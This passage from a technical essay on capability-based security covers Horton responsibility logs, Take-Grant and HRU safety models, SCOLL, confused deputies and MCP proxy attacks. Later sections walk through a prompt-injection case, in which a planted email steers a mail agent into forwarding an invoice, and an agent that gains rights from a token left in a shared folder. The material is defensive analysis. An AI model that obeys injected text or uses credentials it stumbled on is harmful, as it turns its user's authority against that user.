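The names Bob receives have the same weakness, because Alice tells him which Who belongs to Carol and could supply one of her own. The gift exchange would still succeed, but it would prove only that the stub came from the holder of the matching Be.

### Requests made for someone else

Horton can't detect when one person acts for another. If Mallory sends Bob some text and Bob's program adds it to the page, Carol's log contains only Bob's name. Bob has given Mallory the authority to change the page, even though she never had permission to edit it.

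This limits how well Horton can show auditors who could have read a file. In an exchange on the Cryptography mailing list, *Do capabilities work?*, a critic complained that capability systems need significant help to show this, and a reply recommended Horton. Carol can list everyone for whom she has made a stub, but not everyone who might have read the page through one of those stubs.

Bob has a reason to introduce Mallory to Carol rather than relay her edits, because Carol then logs the edits under Mallory's name and Bob isn't blamed for them. This incentive works only on someone who expects to suffer from being blamed. Bob could also give away his Be, which would let its new holder open gifts meant for him.

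Shapiro (2025), in *A thought on principals*, began the discussion in which Miller listed the three parties. He proposed identifying users by labelling the collection of capabilities each one gets after logging in. Karp, Horton's co-author, objected that the label doesn't identify a person if people share their login credentials. He argued that an auditor can learn whom to hold responsible, but not who did it. Ben Laurie agreed, but said auditors don't want to hear this. Karp replied, "The auditors just want someone to blame," and said that would be whoever shared the credentials. When another participant didn't want to take the blame for stolen credentials, Karp asked whether someone who had clicked on a phishing link shouldn't be blamed.

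### Responsibility and proof

Carol can trust her log enough to stop serving Bob, because she wrote it. But she can't use it to prove anything to a judge, since she could have invented Bob's edit or made it herself through S3. Miller and colleagues accepted this to avoid non-repudiation, which would give one party evidence that another couldn't deny.

In the 2025 discussion, Miller said Horton would provide non-repudiation only if the capability system underneath did. Without non-repudiation, an auditor who believes each party's own records can still use Horton's logs. Comparing the logs may also help. If Alice and Bob both recorded the request to proofread and are not colluding, an invented entry in one log is easier to spot.

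Karp suggested that certificates could assign responsibility more directly. Each person who delegates access signs a certificate that identifies the recipient by a name the delegator recognizes, and a verifier checks the whole chain. If Alice delegates to Bob and Bob to Dave, Alice holds Bob responsible for Dave's misuse, and Bob then holds Dave responsible. Miller thought this logic was close, if not identical, to Horton's. Karp suspected the two might be equivalent, but neither he nor Miller offered a proof.

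Even undeniable evidence of a request wouldn't establish who was at fault. Bob's program might damage the page because it has a bug or because Alice gave it misleading instructions, and Carol's log would contain the same entry in both cases.

### The cost of the extra layer

Ordinarily, Alice's program can pass an object to Bob's as an argument in one call. With Horton, this takes four calls between the parties' objects: an introduction to Carol, a request to Bob, Bob's call to the function in the gift, and Carol's call that delivers the stub. Carol must also be reachable during the introduction. Miller and colleagues noted that SPKI, a certificate system, avoids involving Carol when Alice delegates access, and suggested trying to reproduce this with capabilities.

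Horton's designers published complete implementations in Java and E. Terse Systems' *Responsibility Tracking in Ocaps* (2018) announced a Scala version, which required changes to the library's seals. Because Scala checks types before a program runs, the programmer has to write a proxy for each type of object. The sample in Terse Systems' *Responsibility Tracking (Horton)* produces a misleading log entry, "Bob asks me to meet Carol", because its proxy passes itself as an argument to a request that should have none, and Horton then performs an introduction nobody asked for.

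tvcutsem's JavaScript version creates proxies for any type automatically but handles only some of what programs exchange. It rejects an argument that is an ordinary object without a proxy, even a harmless record of data. It also returns results without wrapping them. If the page had a method that returned its history as an object, Bob would get a direct reference to the history, and Carol's log would contain nothing about how he used it.

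### Horton and AI agents

persona-garden-patch's *Miller, Donnelley & Karp (2007) Delegating Responsibility in Digital Systems*, a set of informal notes, proposes using Horton for an orchestrator, an AI agent that assigns work to other agents. The notes include no implementation, and they give the orchestrator Carol's role. It would more naturally be Alice, introducing a worker agent, Bob, to a service run by Carol.

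In that arrangement, the service's log would still contain each worker's name and introducer after the worker had finished. Bucci, Caballero and Karp write in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* that the chain of delegation behind an agent's action has often disappeared by the time anyone investigates it. The log could help with this problem. The harness would have to keep each worker's Be out of the model's text, because anyone who learned it could open the worker's gifts.

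Bucci, Caballero and colleagues doubt that tracking responsibility helps much with agents. In *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft that Karp edited, they argue that it loses nearly all its benefit because nobody can punish an agent, especially if the agent exists for only a few seconds. This seems too pessimistic about Horton, because Carol can shut off a worker's stub to stop further damage without punishing anyone. But a malicious user can start another agent, as the draft points out, so Carol also needs someone longer-lived to hold responsible.

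Horton would direct her to the introducer, and through earlier introductions perhaps to the person who started the orchestrator. The draft is inconsistent about whether that person is to blame. According to one passage, only the person who assigned the task can be responsible, or possibly the companies that supplied the model and its tools. According to another, blaming whoever wrote the prompt doesn't seem fair, because an agent can do harm while carrying out an innocuous request.

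## Formal models of authority that include amplification

Horton's logs help Carol only after someone has misused her page. Before she shares it, she may want to know whether a given program could ever get a particular right to it. Computer scientists call this the safety question. To answer it, they build a model that includes only who holds which rights and the rules for how rights move.

A model can miss a real leak or raise a false alarm, in which a program gets a right in the model that it could never get in the real system. A safe approximation never misses a leak, because everything that can happen in the real system can also happen in the model. Amplification makes it harder to build a safe approximation without many false alarms.

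### Take-Grant

The Take-Grant model represents a system as a graph. Each point is a program or an object, and an arrow from x to y lists the rights that x has over y. Jaradin, Spiessens and Van Roy (2005), in *SCOLL*, summarize its rules:

- **Take:** if x has the take right over y, and y has some right over z, then x can get that right over z.
- **Grant:** if x has the grant right over y, and x has some right over z, then x can give y that right over z.
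- **Create:** x can create a new object with any rights over it.
- **Remove:** x can give up rights.

Rights can also travel against the direction of an arrow. Suppose Alice has the take right over Bob and can read a file. She has no grant right over Bob, but they can still get the right to him:

1. Bob creates an object n and keeps the take and grant rights over it.
2. Alice takes Bob's grant right over n.
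3. Alice grants n her right to read the file.
4. Bob takes that right from n.

A similar method sends rights backwards along a grant arrow, so if every point is a program willing to cooperate, rights can move both ways along any take or grant arrow. The rules cannot connect two groups of programs that have no such arrow between them. Alice can therefore eventually read a file if and only if some program in her group can already read it.

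A computer can find Alice's group by following each arrow once, so the time it needs grows linearly with the size of the graph. Lipton and Snyder published a linear-time method in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* (1977). Objects that never act, such as segments of memory, complicate the search, but it still takes linear time.

The model is simple because it leaves out what most programs do. Jaradin and colleagues consider its main weaknesses to be that it cannot describe programs with restricted behaviour and that it focuses on rights instead of authority.

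### Why unsealing doesn't fit

Alice needs to hold only a take arrow to Bob to take a right from him, but a program needs to hold both a sealed box and the matching unsealer to open the box. The following example is worked out from the rules above and does not come from a publication.

```
Fred    --grant-->  Manager
Fred    --hold-->   Box10      Box10 --read, write--> Segment10
Molly   --hold-->   Box11      Box11 --read, write--> Segment11
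Manager --unseal--> mailbox brand
```

The hold right lets a program keep a box and pass it on, but not open it. No take or grant arrow connects Molly's program to any other, so it can't give Box11 to anyone. The example also assumes that the manager never passes on its unsealer. In the real system, the manager can open Box10 once Fred gives it the box, but it can never open Box11.

Take-Grant has no rule that turns hold and unseal rights into read and write rights. Replacing each hold right with a take right would not help, because Fred could then open Box10 himself. Leaving unsealing out of the model would also leave out the manager's access to Segment10.

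One repair is to treat the manager as if it had standing access to every box, by adding a take arrow from the manager to each box of its brand. The real rule for a manager M, a box b and a brand k is:

hold(M, b) and unseal(M, k) and brand(b) = k → M gets b's rights over its contents

The repair drops the condition hold(M, b). The weaker rule still applies wherever the original did, so the model covers every real sequence of steps and is a safe approximation. But it gives a false alarm for Box11, because the rule does not check whether anyone has presented the box.

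| Can the manager ever read... | Real system | Unsealing left out | Standing access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segment10? | Yes | No (missed leak) | Yes |
| Segment11? | No | No | Yes (false alarm) |

With the added arrows, the model describes a manager with a private table of strong capabilities. Designers wanted amplification to make that table unnecessary, so the model can't show this benefit.

A more careful analysis restores the missing condition in stages:

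1. Start without the added take arrows, and find every box that the manager could come to hold.
2. Add a take arrow from the manager to each of those boxes.
3. Search again, because an opened box may contain a capability that leads to more boxes. Stop when a search finds no new ones.

In the example, the first search finds only Box10 and the second finds nothing new, so the false alarm disappears. With n boxes, the analysis needs at most n + 1 searches. It can ignore boxes sealed later, since whoever seals one could pass its contents along the same arrows instead. The result is still a worst case, because the analysis assumes that Fred will present his box if he can.

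### Rules that check two rights

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) describes a much more general model, in which designers write their own rules for changing an access matrix. Each rule, called a command, checks whether certain cells contain certain rights. If they do, it carries out a fixed list of operations, each of which enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or object. A starting matrix is unsafe for a right if some sequence of commands can enter that right in a cell that did not contain it before.

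Amplification is easy to write as a command. This one works roughly like a Hydra template for mailboxes:

```
command AMPLIFY(manager, mailbox)
  if send-mail in (manager, mailbox) and
     open-mail in (manager, manager)
  then enter write into (manager, mailbox)
end
```

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer the safety question for every system in their model. They showed that commands can imitate any Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each subject stands for one cell of the tape and owns the subject that stands for the next cell. Its rights to itself record the symbol in the cell and, if the machine is reading that cell, the machine's state. When the machine reaches unused tape, a command creates another subject. The right that represents the machine's final state leaks only if the machine reaches that state, and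 no algorithm can predict for every machine whether it will.

Their commands check up to three rights, and they delete rights as well as add them. In 1978, Harrison and Ruzzo explored whether simpler rules would be easier to analyse by studying monotonic systems, which never delete or destroy anything. UC Davis' course notes, *April 7, 2017 Outline* (2017), list the results. If each command in a monotonic system checks at most one right, an algorithm can always decide safety. If commands may check two, as AMPLIFY does, no general algorithm exists.

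It may still be possible to analyse a particular system with amplification. Take-Grant's rules also check two rights each. To take Bob's right to read a file, Alice needs the take right over Bob, and Bob needs the right to read the file. Without the remove rule, which never helps to spread a right, Take-Grant is therefore a monotonic system with two conditions, yet its safety question can be answered in linear time. The 1978 result shows that no single method works for every system in this class, but many of them can be analysed with more specific methods.

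AMPLIFY also performs only one operation. Harrison and colleagues gave an algorithm for systems in which every command performs a single operation, however many rights it checks. In such a system, no command can both create an object and enter rights for it. Commands recognize objects only by their rights, so an analyst never has to consider more than one new subject. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found that a proof of this case's complexity relied on the false assumption that deletions could be ignored. Lecture slides from Purdue University still list the case as decidable.

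Adding amplification to a system of this kind would leave its safety question decidable, because a template that gives several rights can be split into several commands that each enter one right. The question also stays decidable in any system that never creates subjects or objects, though the answer may take impractically long to compute. So the difficulty comes from combining rules that check several rights with unlimited creation of objects that already have rights attached. Real systems usually create such objects. Creating a file, for example, normally makes its creator the owner, which takes two operations.

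Harrison and colleagues also stressed that their theorem does not prevent anyone from proving a particular system safe. Miller and Shapiro complain that people often misread the theorem to mean that safety is never decidable. They say it shows only that undecidable rules are "depressingly easy" to design, and they cite three protection systems shown to be decidably safe.

Even when it is decidable whether a right can spread, the answer may not be useful. If Sandy considers giving Fred a send-only reference to her mailbox, the test will show that rights to the mailbox can spread, because she could give them to anyone herself. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest removing Sandy, and anyone else she trusts, from the matrix before testing. But if she removes the mailbox manager, the test no longer covers amplification. If she leaves it in, the test counts everything the manager's rights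 would let it do. Neither version describes a manager that only opens a mailbox, adds one message and returns nothing.

### Behaviour as rules in SCOLL

SCOLL, short for Safe Collaboration Language, lets an analyst describe what trusted programs do. Fred Spiessens developed it with Yves Jaradin and Peter Van Roy. A SCOLL model has facts about what each program knows, such as which objects it can access, and facts about its behaviour, such as what it is willing to send or accept. A capability moves only if one program sends it and the other accepts it. In simplified form, the rule for A calling B and passing X is:

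```
access(A, B) and access(A, X) and
iEmit(A, B, X) and rCollect(B, A)   →  access(B, X)
```

Here iEmit(A, B, X) means that A tries to call B and pass it X, and rCollect(B, A) means that B tries to accept what A passes. The analyst assumes that an untrusted program sends and accepts everything it can.

To answer a safety question, the analyst's tool starts with the initial facts and applies every rule whose conditions hold. The new facts may allow more rules to apply, so the tool repeats the process until it adds nothing new, a result called a fixed point. The process always ends because the model has a fixed number of programs and the tool never removes a fact. If the forbidden fact is not in the fixed point, the real system is safe, provided the model covers everything the real programs might do.

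Jaradin and colleagues let a program's reply depend on what its caller passed in the same call. They don't give an unsealer as an example, but this is the kind of rule one needs:

```
rCollected(Unsealer, P, Box10)  →  rEmit(Unsealer, P, Segment10)
```

If a program P passes Box10 to the unsealer, the unsealer tries to return Segment10 to P. A similar rule connects Box11 to Segment11, but it never applies in the earlier example because no program that can call the unsealer ever gets Box11. SCOLL can therefore avoid the false alarm without giving the manager standing access.

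The false alarm can return if the analyst simplifies the model too much. SCOLL keeps the number of programs fixed by letting one item in the model stand for many real objects, including those that programs create later. If a single item stands for all the boxes and another for all the segments, presenting Box10 appears to open Box11 too. The analyst can remove the alarm by modelling those two boxes separately. *Patterns of Safe Collaboration* (Spiessens, 2007) recommends starting with a crude model and adding detail only where the analysis needs it.

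Facts only accumulate in the model, so it also can't directly represent that a program has stopped using a right. Once a manager has opened Box10, it can read Segment10 for the rest of the analysis. Hydra's practice of erasing an amplified capability when a call returns would not change the result.

Spiessens's tool, SCOLLAR, can also work backwards from a safety requirement, searching for restrictions on trusted programs that prevent a leak but still let the programs do their jobs. In one example, Alice gives Bob a caretaker, a forwarder to Carol that Alice can later switch off. Carol must not return a direct reference to herself when Bob calls her through the caretaker, because he could use that reference after Alice switched the caretaker off. SCOLLAR found three ways to restrict Carol's behaviour that keep this pattern safe. A designer could use the same kind of analysis to find out what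 a mailbox manager must never return to its callers.

### Checking the unsealer's own code

A SCOLL rule for an unsealer assumes that the unsealer works. Murray (2010), in *Analysing the Security Properties of Object-Capability Patterns*, tested this assumption for the implementation in which a genuine box copies its contents into a shared variable. He described each object in CSP, a mathematical notation for programs that exchange messages. The FDR tool then checked every sequence of messages the objects could produce against those a specification allowed.

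Murray's model contained an unsealer, its shared variable, one box, the object sealed inside it, and Alice. Alice and the sealed object held every capability in the model except those for the shared variable, and could use them in any way. The specification allowed the unsealer to return the box's contents only if its caller had presented that box or something that forwarded calls to it. Murray couldn't require a genuine box, because forwarders are supposed to work in this implementation.

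When the objects ran concurrently, FDR took less than ten seconds to find the race that makes this implementation unsafe with multiple threads. In that race, Alice called the genuine box while the unsealer was waiting for an impostor to return.

Murray then let only one object run at a time, as in the language for which the pattern was designed. He allowed one call to the unsealer to begin before an earlier one had finished. FDR found another failure:

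1. Alice calls the unsealer with an impostor in place of a box.
2. The unsealer clears the variable and calls the impostor.
3. The impostor calls the unsealer again, this time with the genuine box.
4. The second call opens the box and returns its contents, but leaves a copy in the variable.
5. The impostor returns without writing anything to the variable.
6. The first call finds the copy and returns it to Alice.

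A language expert had published this version of the code, and its readers missed the fault for months before David Wagner described it. Murray chose the code because the fault was already known, and his test shows that the method can find errors of this kind. He believed no tool had automatically detected such a fault in an object-capability pattern before. When he changed the unsealer to clear the variable after reading it, the code passed the test.

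In both failures, the unsealer returned something that a sealer had sealed, so Morris's authentication guarantee still held. But the contents did not belong to the object that the caller presented. A mailbox manager, for example, could open someone else's mailbox instead of the one Fred handed over. A proof that every unsealed value was once sealed would therefore not rule out either failure.

The successful test covered only one small system, with at most one call nested inside another. Murray showed how to extend results like this to systems of any size, by letting one untrusted object in the model do everything that a group of real ones could do. He strongly suspected that deeper nesting would cause no new problems, but left the proof to future work. A program logic, like the one Swasey, Garg and Dreyer developed for object-capability patterns, can avoid such limits because a proof can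 use an invariant that covers any number of calls.

This analysis would be difficult in SCOLL. Murray points out that SCOLL can't directly describe a system in which only one object runs at a time. Once an object becomes active in a SCOLL model, it stays active, so the model would still show the failure that occurs when objects run at the same time, even for corrected code. The analyst would also have to add facts to record which objects had forwarded calls to the box. SCOLL is better suited to working out what a correct unsealer allows other programs to do.

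### Proofs that authority never grows

Some designers claim that authority never grows in their systems, even though those systems support amplification. CHERI's designers, for example, call it monotonic despite its unseal instruction. Whether such a claim is true depends on whether it counts only the rights a program can use immediately or all the rights it can obtain. D(S) is the set of rights a program can obtain from the items S using the system's own operations, which on CHERI include unsealing. If a library holds both a box and the matching key, D(S) already includes the right to use the box's contents. Unsealing the box gives the library a capability it can use immediately, but does not enlarge D(S).

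The growth happens earlier, when Fred's program passes the box to the library. If the library holds the items S and receives the box b, then D(S ∪ {b}) can contain rights that are in neither D(S) nor D({b}). A theorem that D(S) never grows while a program runs alone would therefore not limit what that program could do after receiving a box from another program. To establish that limit, an analyst has to start with everything both programs hold, or show that the box can never reach the library.

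According to Murray, researchers have often used variants of Take-Grant to work out how capabilities can spread in capability operating systems, including seL4, a small kernel whose design follows the object-capability model. He notes that these variants treat every program as untrusted and don't describe its behaviour. Researchers can therefore use them to prove that a capability can't reach an isolated program, but not that a mailbox manager uses its amplified rights only to add messages.

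A model that leaves out amplification can be reliable for a confined program only if the program can never combine the two items that amplification requires. In EROS, which appears to have kept KeyKOS's brands, an analyst would have to show that the program can't obtain a process creator. Otherwise the program might later receive a start capability for one of that creator's processes and use the creator to open it, even though the model's graph contains no path to the process's contents.

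Shapiro said in a 2004 talk that EROS had a decidable access model and a verified confinement mechanism, but that nobody had verified the implementation and nobody would. The confinement proof therefore can't rule out a kernel bug that makes two different brands appear to match.

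## Confused deputies compared with designed amplification

A kernel that checks every template and brand correctly can still carry out a harmful request because the program making the request used the wrong party's authority. Norman Hardy, the designer of KeyKOS, named this problem the confused deputy in 1988. Type managers are at risk of it too, because they also use powers their callers lack on objects their callers choose.

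### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story from about 1977. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, kept a compiler called FORT in a system directory, SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output.

Tymshare's programmers also wanted to know which language features people used, so they had the compiler record statistics in another file, (SYSX)STAT. To let it write there, they gave it a "home files license", which allowed a program to write to any file in its own directory. The company's billing file, (SYSX)BILL, was in the same directory. A user who had learned this name gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. When the compiler tried to open the file, the operating system allowed it because of the license, and the debugging output replaced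 the billing records.

Hardy considered several checks that the compiler could make, and rejected them all:

- It could refuse to write to other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there.
- It could refuse names in SYSX, but someone with proper access to SYSX might want output there. The directory's name also didn't exist when the programmers wrote this code.
- It could refuse (SYSX)BILL, but SYSX contained other sensitive files, and the programmers would have to change the compiler whenever someone added another.

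The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the programmers added the license. To notice the problem, they would have had to examine every place where the compiler wrote a file.

The operating system opened a file for the compiler if either the user's permissions or the compiler's license allowed writing to it. Debugging output should have required the user's permission, and statistics the license, but the compiler had no way to specify which to check. The request to write debugging output to (SYSX)BILL therefore succeeded because the license covered that file, even though the user was not allowed to write to it.

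Tymshare added a system call for "switching hats", which let the compiler choose one of its two authorities before opening a file. This would have stopped the attack, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and the system had kinds of authority other than file access. In Hardy's capability version, the compiler holds a capability for the statistics file and the user supplies one for the debugging file. A user who has no capability for the billing file therefore cannot make the compiler write debugging output to it.

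### The compiler beside a type manager

The mailbox manager also writes to a place its caller can't. The table compares the compiler with a manager that uses a Hydra template to deliver Fred's message.

| | Hardy's compiler | Mailbox manager |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates the object? | The user, with a name that anyone can type | Fred, with a capability that someone gave him |
| Who authorizes the act? | The compiler's license alone | Fred's send right and the manager's template together |
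| What is gained? | The user gains authority to overwrite files in SYSX | The manager gains permission to write to one mailbox, and Fred has authority to add a message |
| Who can see it? | Anyone who reads all the code that opens files | Anyone who can read the template and list its holders |

The compiler's license applied to every file it opened, whether or not the license was intended for that file. Miller, Yee and Shapiro's *Capability Myths Demolished* calls this ambient authority, which a program exercises without selecting it. The paper compares it to a door that opens by itself for anyone allowed through. Hydra's template applies only to the argument in its own position in the call, so it can't affect the other files and mailboxes the manager uses.

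The attack did not change the compiler's permissions. The user gained no permission but did gain authority, because the compiler would now write to the billing file on request. During Fred's call, by contrast, the manager's permission increases by an amount the template's author set in advance.

These differences don't make the manager safe by definition. In the online discussion *Confused deputy*, Karp (2026) describes a confused deputy as a program that "uses its permissions on a resource designated by somebody else". Taken literally, this covers every type manager that amplifies. A useful definition must also depend on whether the caller had a right to what the program did.

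### A delete procedure that accepts a read-only reference

Suppose a programmer adds a Datafile-Delete procedure to Hydra's Datafile type. The procedure destroys a file's contents by deleting the capabilities for its Data objects. According to Cohen and Jefferson, an object becomes eligible for destruction once no capabilities for it remain.

Sandy owns a Datafile D and gives Fred a capability with the right to read it. She leaves in MDFYRTS, the right to modify that amplification can't restore, because the read procedure records the date of each use. She removes the type's delete right. The programmer could write the template for Datafile-Delete in two ways:

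```
          type       required rights   new rights
Faulty    Datafile   none              KILLRTS, MDFYRTS
Correct   Datafile   delete            KILLRTS, MDFYRTS
```

With the faulty template, Fred's call goes as follows:

1. Fred passes (D, {read, MDFYRTS}) to Datafile-Delete.
2. The kernel confirms that D is a Datafile. The template requires no rights, so there is nothing else to check.
3. The procedure receives (D, {KILLRTS, MDFYRTS}) and empties the C-list.

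Datafile-Delete is a confused deputy because it has used its own authority to destroy a file for someone who could only read it. Nobody forged a capability, and the kernel followed its rules. With the correct template, the kernel rejects the call before the procedure's code runs, because {delete} is not a subset of {read, MDFYRTS}.

Only the required-rights check makes this distinction. The type check passes because D is a Datafile, and a brand or seal would match for the same reason. If Sandy had removed MDFYRTS, her file would have survived even with the faulty template, but the read procedure could not have recorded the date.

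The example also shows that the usual argument for capabilities fails under amplification. In Karp's discussion, William Leslie argued that if a deputy uses a capability its client provided, the client must already have authority to use the resource. This is true if the deputy has only the rights that came with the capability. Amplification replaces those rights with others, so Fred's ability to present D is no longer evidence that he may do what the procedure does to it. The required-rights check restores that evidence by testing whether Fred's own capability for D carries the rights the procedure requires of its caller.

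Mark Miller offered a similar informal rule in that discussion, that a deputy which doesn't use rights amplification is probably not vulnerable to confused deputy attacks. A reviewer can therefore start with the deputies that do use it, though the rule doesn't imply that amplification is itself a flaw.

The faulty procedure is still less dangerous than Hardy's compiler. Fred can delete only Datafiles for which someone has given him a capability, whereas a Tymshare user could overwrite any file in SYSX whose name they knew.

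### Whether capabilities remove confused deputies

Hardy wrote that the loss of the billing records convinced him capabilities were necessary. Miller and colleagues claimed that object-capability systems give "much better support" for avoiding confused deputies than access control lists do, based on two properties of these systems. First, designating a resource always conveys the authority to use it, so a caller can't name a file it has no access to. Second, there is no ambient authority, so a deputy has to select each authority it uses.

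That claim is weaker than saying capabilities make confused deputies impossible. Karp asked whether anyone had proved the stronger claim. Leslie replied that a programmer can still build a confused deputy by putting the deputy's capabilities in a map and letting the client choose one. If the client chooses by plain name, the deputy has the same fault as Hardy's compiler. A mailbox manager with a private table would also have this fault if it accepted a mailbox's number instead of a weak capability for the mailbox.

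Miller replied that a deputy isn't vulnerable if it accepts designations only as object capabilities. He called this a severe restriction that many normal deputies don't meet, although he thought most of them were safe anyway. Karp found the formal argument he wanted in Spiessens's thesis.

In 2016, Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, challenged the stronger claim with what they believed was the first formal definition of the problem. They modelled programs in a small language in which every memory location has an owner and every piece of code runs with a maximum authority. A program has a gap where an attacker can insert code, and the attacker wants to change certain locations. The program is free of confused deputy attacks if, whenever it finishes, at least one of these conditions holds for each of those locations:

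1. The location would have had the same final value whatever code the attacker inserted.
2. The attacker could have written that final value there directly, using only its own authority.

In a simplified version of Hardy's story, the attacker tells the compiler to write its output to a protected location. Ordinary access control allows the write because it checks only the compiler's authority. A capability system prevents it because the attacker would have to pass the compiler a write capability for that location, and can't obtain one.

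Rajani and colleagues then found three attacks that capabilities don't stop:

| Attack | What the deputy does | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|
| Value attack | Copies a public location into a protected one | The value it copies |
| Implicit influence | Writes 41 or 42 to a protected location, depending on a public true-or-false value | Which number it writes |
| Initial heap attack | Finds a write capability for a protected location already in memory and writes a public value through it | The value it writes |

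In these attacks, the deputy already has the capability and the attacker never supplies one. Rajani and colleagues compare the value attack to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the web server passes them to a database the attacker can't reach.

Hardy and Karp define the confused deputy problem by who designates the resource, while Rajani and colleagues define it by who influences the resource's contents. Rajani's group calls its three attacks implicit designation, but this uses "designation" loosely, since in the first two the attacker has no influence over which location the deputy writes to. Capabilities prevent the failure in Hardy's story but not the other attacks, which are real dangers. Someone choosing a security mechanism needs to know both facts, whichever attacks count as confused deputy attacks.

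The definition based on influence is also too broad for type managers. When Fred sends a message through a correct mailbox manager, the mailbox's segment changes in a way that depends on what he wrote, and he couldn't have written to the segment directly. Both conditions fail, so ordinary mail delivery counts as an attack.

Rajani and colleagues noticed this with the billing file, where a user can properly affect the bill by compiling a longer program. They therefore let a programmer mark code as endorsed, meaning that it deliberately acts on someone else's behalf, and their revised definition exempts that code. Endorsement allows designed amplification, but the definition doesn't check what endorsed code does, so a programmer could endorse the faulty Datafile-Delete procedure and it would pass.

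They also proved that capabilities prevent every attack that meets their definition if privileged code that isn't endorsed never starts with write capabilities for the protected locations and memory contains none. They considered these restrictions too strong for almost all practical purposes. A type manager, for example, usually needs to write to its own objects.

Their alternative is to track provenance. The system labels each value with the least trusted source that influenced it, and refuses to write the value to a location that this source couldn't write to. Tracking how values are copied stops the value attack and the initial heap attack. To stop implicit influence, the system must also label values according to the decisions that led to them. This full version prevents every attack in their language without restricting the programs, apart from endorsed code, but it has more runtime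 overhead and blocks some harmless programs.

Gallo (2026), in *Full Provenance on the COSS Causal Axis*, a preprint that builds on this work, limits effects instead of labelling values. If a request q leads to an effect e through ordinary steps, the authority C(e) available for the effect must be within the authority C(q) of the request:

C(e) ⊆ C(q)

Under Gallo's rule, the compiler couldn't have overwritten (SYSX)BILL at the request of the Tymshare user, who had no authority over that file. The proof is little more than a chain of inclusions. Recording every cause of an effect is harder, and Gallo leaves that to whoever builds the system. The rule would also stop the mailbox manager from delivering Fred's message, since Fred has no right to write to the segment. Gallo therefore requires a separate, explicitly authorized step wherever a program combines authorities, and designed amplification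 would be such a step.

### Proxy servers and misdirected tokens

A web browser works for both its user and the scripts on the pages she visits. Jagadeesan, Pitcher and Riely (2012) explain that it may add the user's cookies to requests whose addresses come from those pages. Cookies are small pieces of data that can show a site who has logged in. A hostile page can therefore choose a request that the browser sends with the user's authority.

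A similar attack affects the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI agents to tools and data. An MCP proxy server gives agents access to an outside service, such as a calendar. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes a confused deputy attack on these proxies that depends on three things: the proxy uses one fixed identity with the service, new client programs can register with the proxy automatically, and the service remembers a user's consent in a cookie. The attack could go like this:

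1. Sandy approves the proxy, and the service leaves a consent cookie in her browser.
2. Mallory registers her own client with the proxy and sends Sandy a link that starts a connection for it.
3. Sandy opens the link. The service recognizes the proxy's identity and the cookie, so it doesn't ask for her consent again.
4. The proxy sends the resulting authorization code to Mallory's client, which exchanges it for access to Sandy's calendar.

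Sandy agreed to let the proxy use her calendar, but Mallory chose which client would benefit. The proxy can prevent this by asking Sandy to approve each client separately before contacting the service. The July 2026 version of the protocol also deprecates automatic registration, though that alone won't remove it from existing servers.

*Security Best Practices* also warns that an attacker may be able to reuse an access token if a server doesn't check which service the token was for. In token passthrough, the server also forwards such a token unchanged to another service. According to the guidance, this can create a confused deputy, because the receiving service may trust the token as if it belonged to the server or assume that the server has already checked it.

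The July specification of Model Context Protocol (2026) requires clients to name the intended server when they request a token, and servers to accept only tokens issued for them. Like a brand match in KeyKOS, this check shows that a token has reached the right place, but not that Sandy wanted the particular action an agent is about to take with it.

### Text that steers a model

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone puts instructions in text that a language model will read, such as a web page or an email. Suppose Sandy asks an agent to summarize her new mail and reply where necessary. Mallory sends her a message telling the agent to forward the latest invoice to an outside address. If the model produces the tool call Mallory wants, the harness uses Sandy's credentials to send the invoice.

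The agent is in the same position as Hardy's compiler, with authority from one person and instructions from another. But the compiler's programmers knew which lines of code wrote statistics and which wrote debugging output, so they could assign the right authority to each. A model receives Sandy's request and Mallory's message as parts of one text, and either can affect any of its tool calls. Asking the model whose request it is carrying out doesn't solve this, because Mallory's text can influence that answer too.

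Researchers already use Hardy's term for such systems. *ConfusedPilot* (2024) applies it to language models that retrieve documents before answering. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes every agent that acts for a chain of delegators as a potential confused deputy, and proposes limiting the agent to the authority that everyone in the chain has. If Sandy delegates to an orchestrator and the orchestrator delegates to a worker, the worker gets:

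C(Sandy) ∩ C(orchestrator) ∩ C(worker)

This would stop a worker from using powers that Sandy lacks. It wouldn't stop Mallory, because she isn't in the chain. She only wrote a message that the worker read, and Sandy, the orchestrator and the worker are all allowed to send mail.

Giving the agent capabilities instead of names and broad credentials would help more. If the harness gives it a capability to read one folder and another to write to one colleague, Mallory can't use her text to make it send the invoice to anyone else. She can still influence what the agent writes to the colleague (a value attack) or whether it writes at all (implicit influence). Rajani and colleagues found both problems, and capabilities don't prevent either.

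Gallo's rule would cover Mallory if the system recorded her message as a cause of the tool call. An ordinary step with several causes gets only the authority that all of them share:

C(call) ⊆ C(Sandy's request) ∩ C(Mallory's message)

Mallory has no authority over Sandy's mail, so the call fails. But a reply to an honest stranger would fail too, because the stranger's message helped cause the reply. Provenance labels have the same problem. Any text the model has read may have influenced its output, so a cautious system has to give the output the label of the least trusted text.

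The agent can be useful only if a person or program endorses some of its actions despite this influence. Sandy could approve each reply herself, but that takes time and she might miss a bad one. A program outside the model, such as a broker that holds her credentials, could instead decide which replies to allow. That program would itself be a deputy and would need to check what each caller may do.

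## Accidental amplification through resources that agents share

Sandy's mail agent worked alone, so its power came from the credentials she had given it. In a team, an agent can also gain power from things that people and other agents leave within its reach. An administrator may give each agent only a few rights, check them all, and still miss what an agent can do with a folder, task list or memory it shares with the others.

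*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) includes in an agent's authority anything the agent could do with any credential or tool server it can reach, whereas the administrator's lists cover only permissions.

### Three ways to gain

An agent can gain rights by finding a credential in a shared store. Suppose Sandy's company has a research agent that may read the project folder and use the web, but has no right to change the company's code. Months ago, a colleague saved an access token for the code repository in a note in that folder. Once the agent has read the note, it can use the token to change the code.

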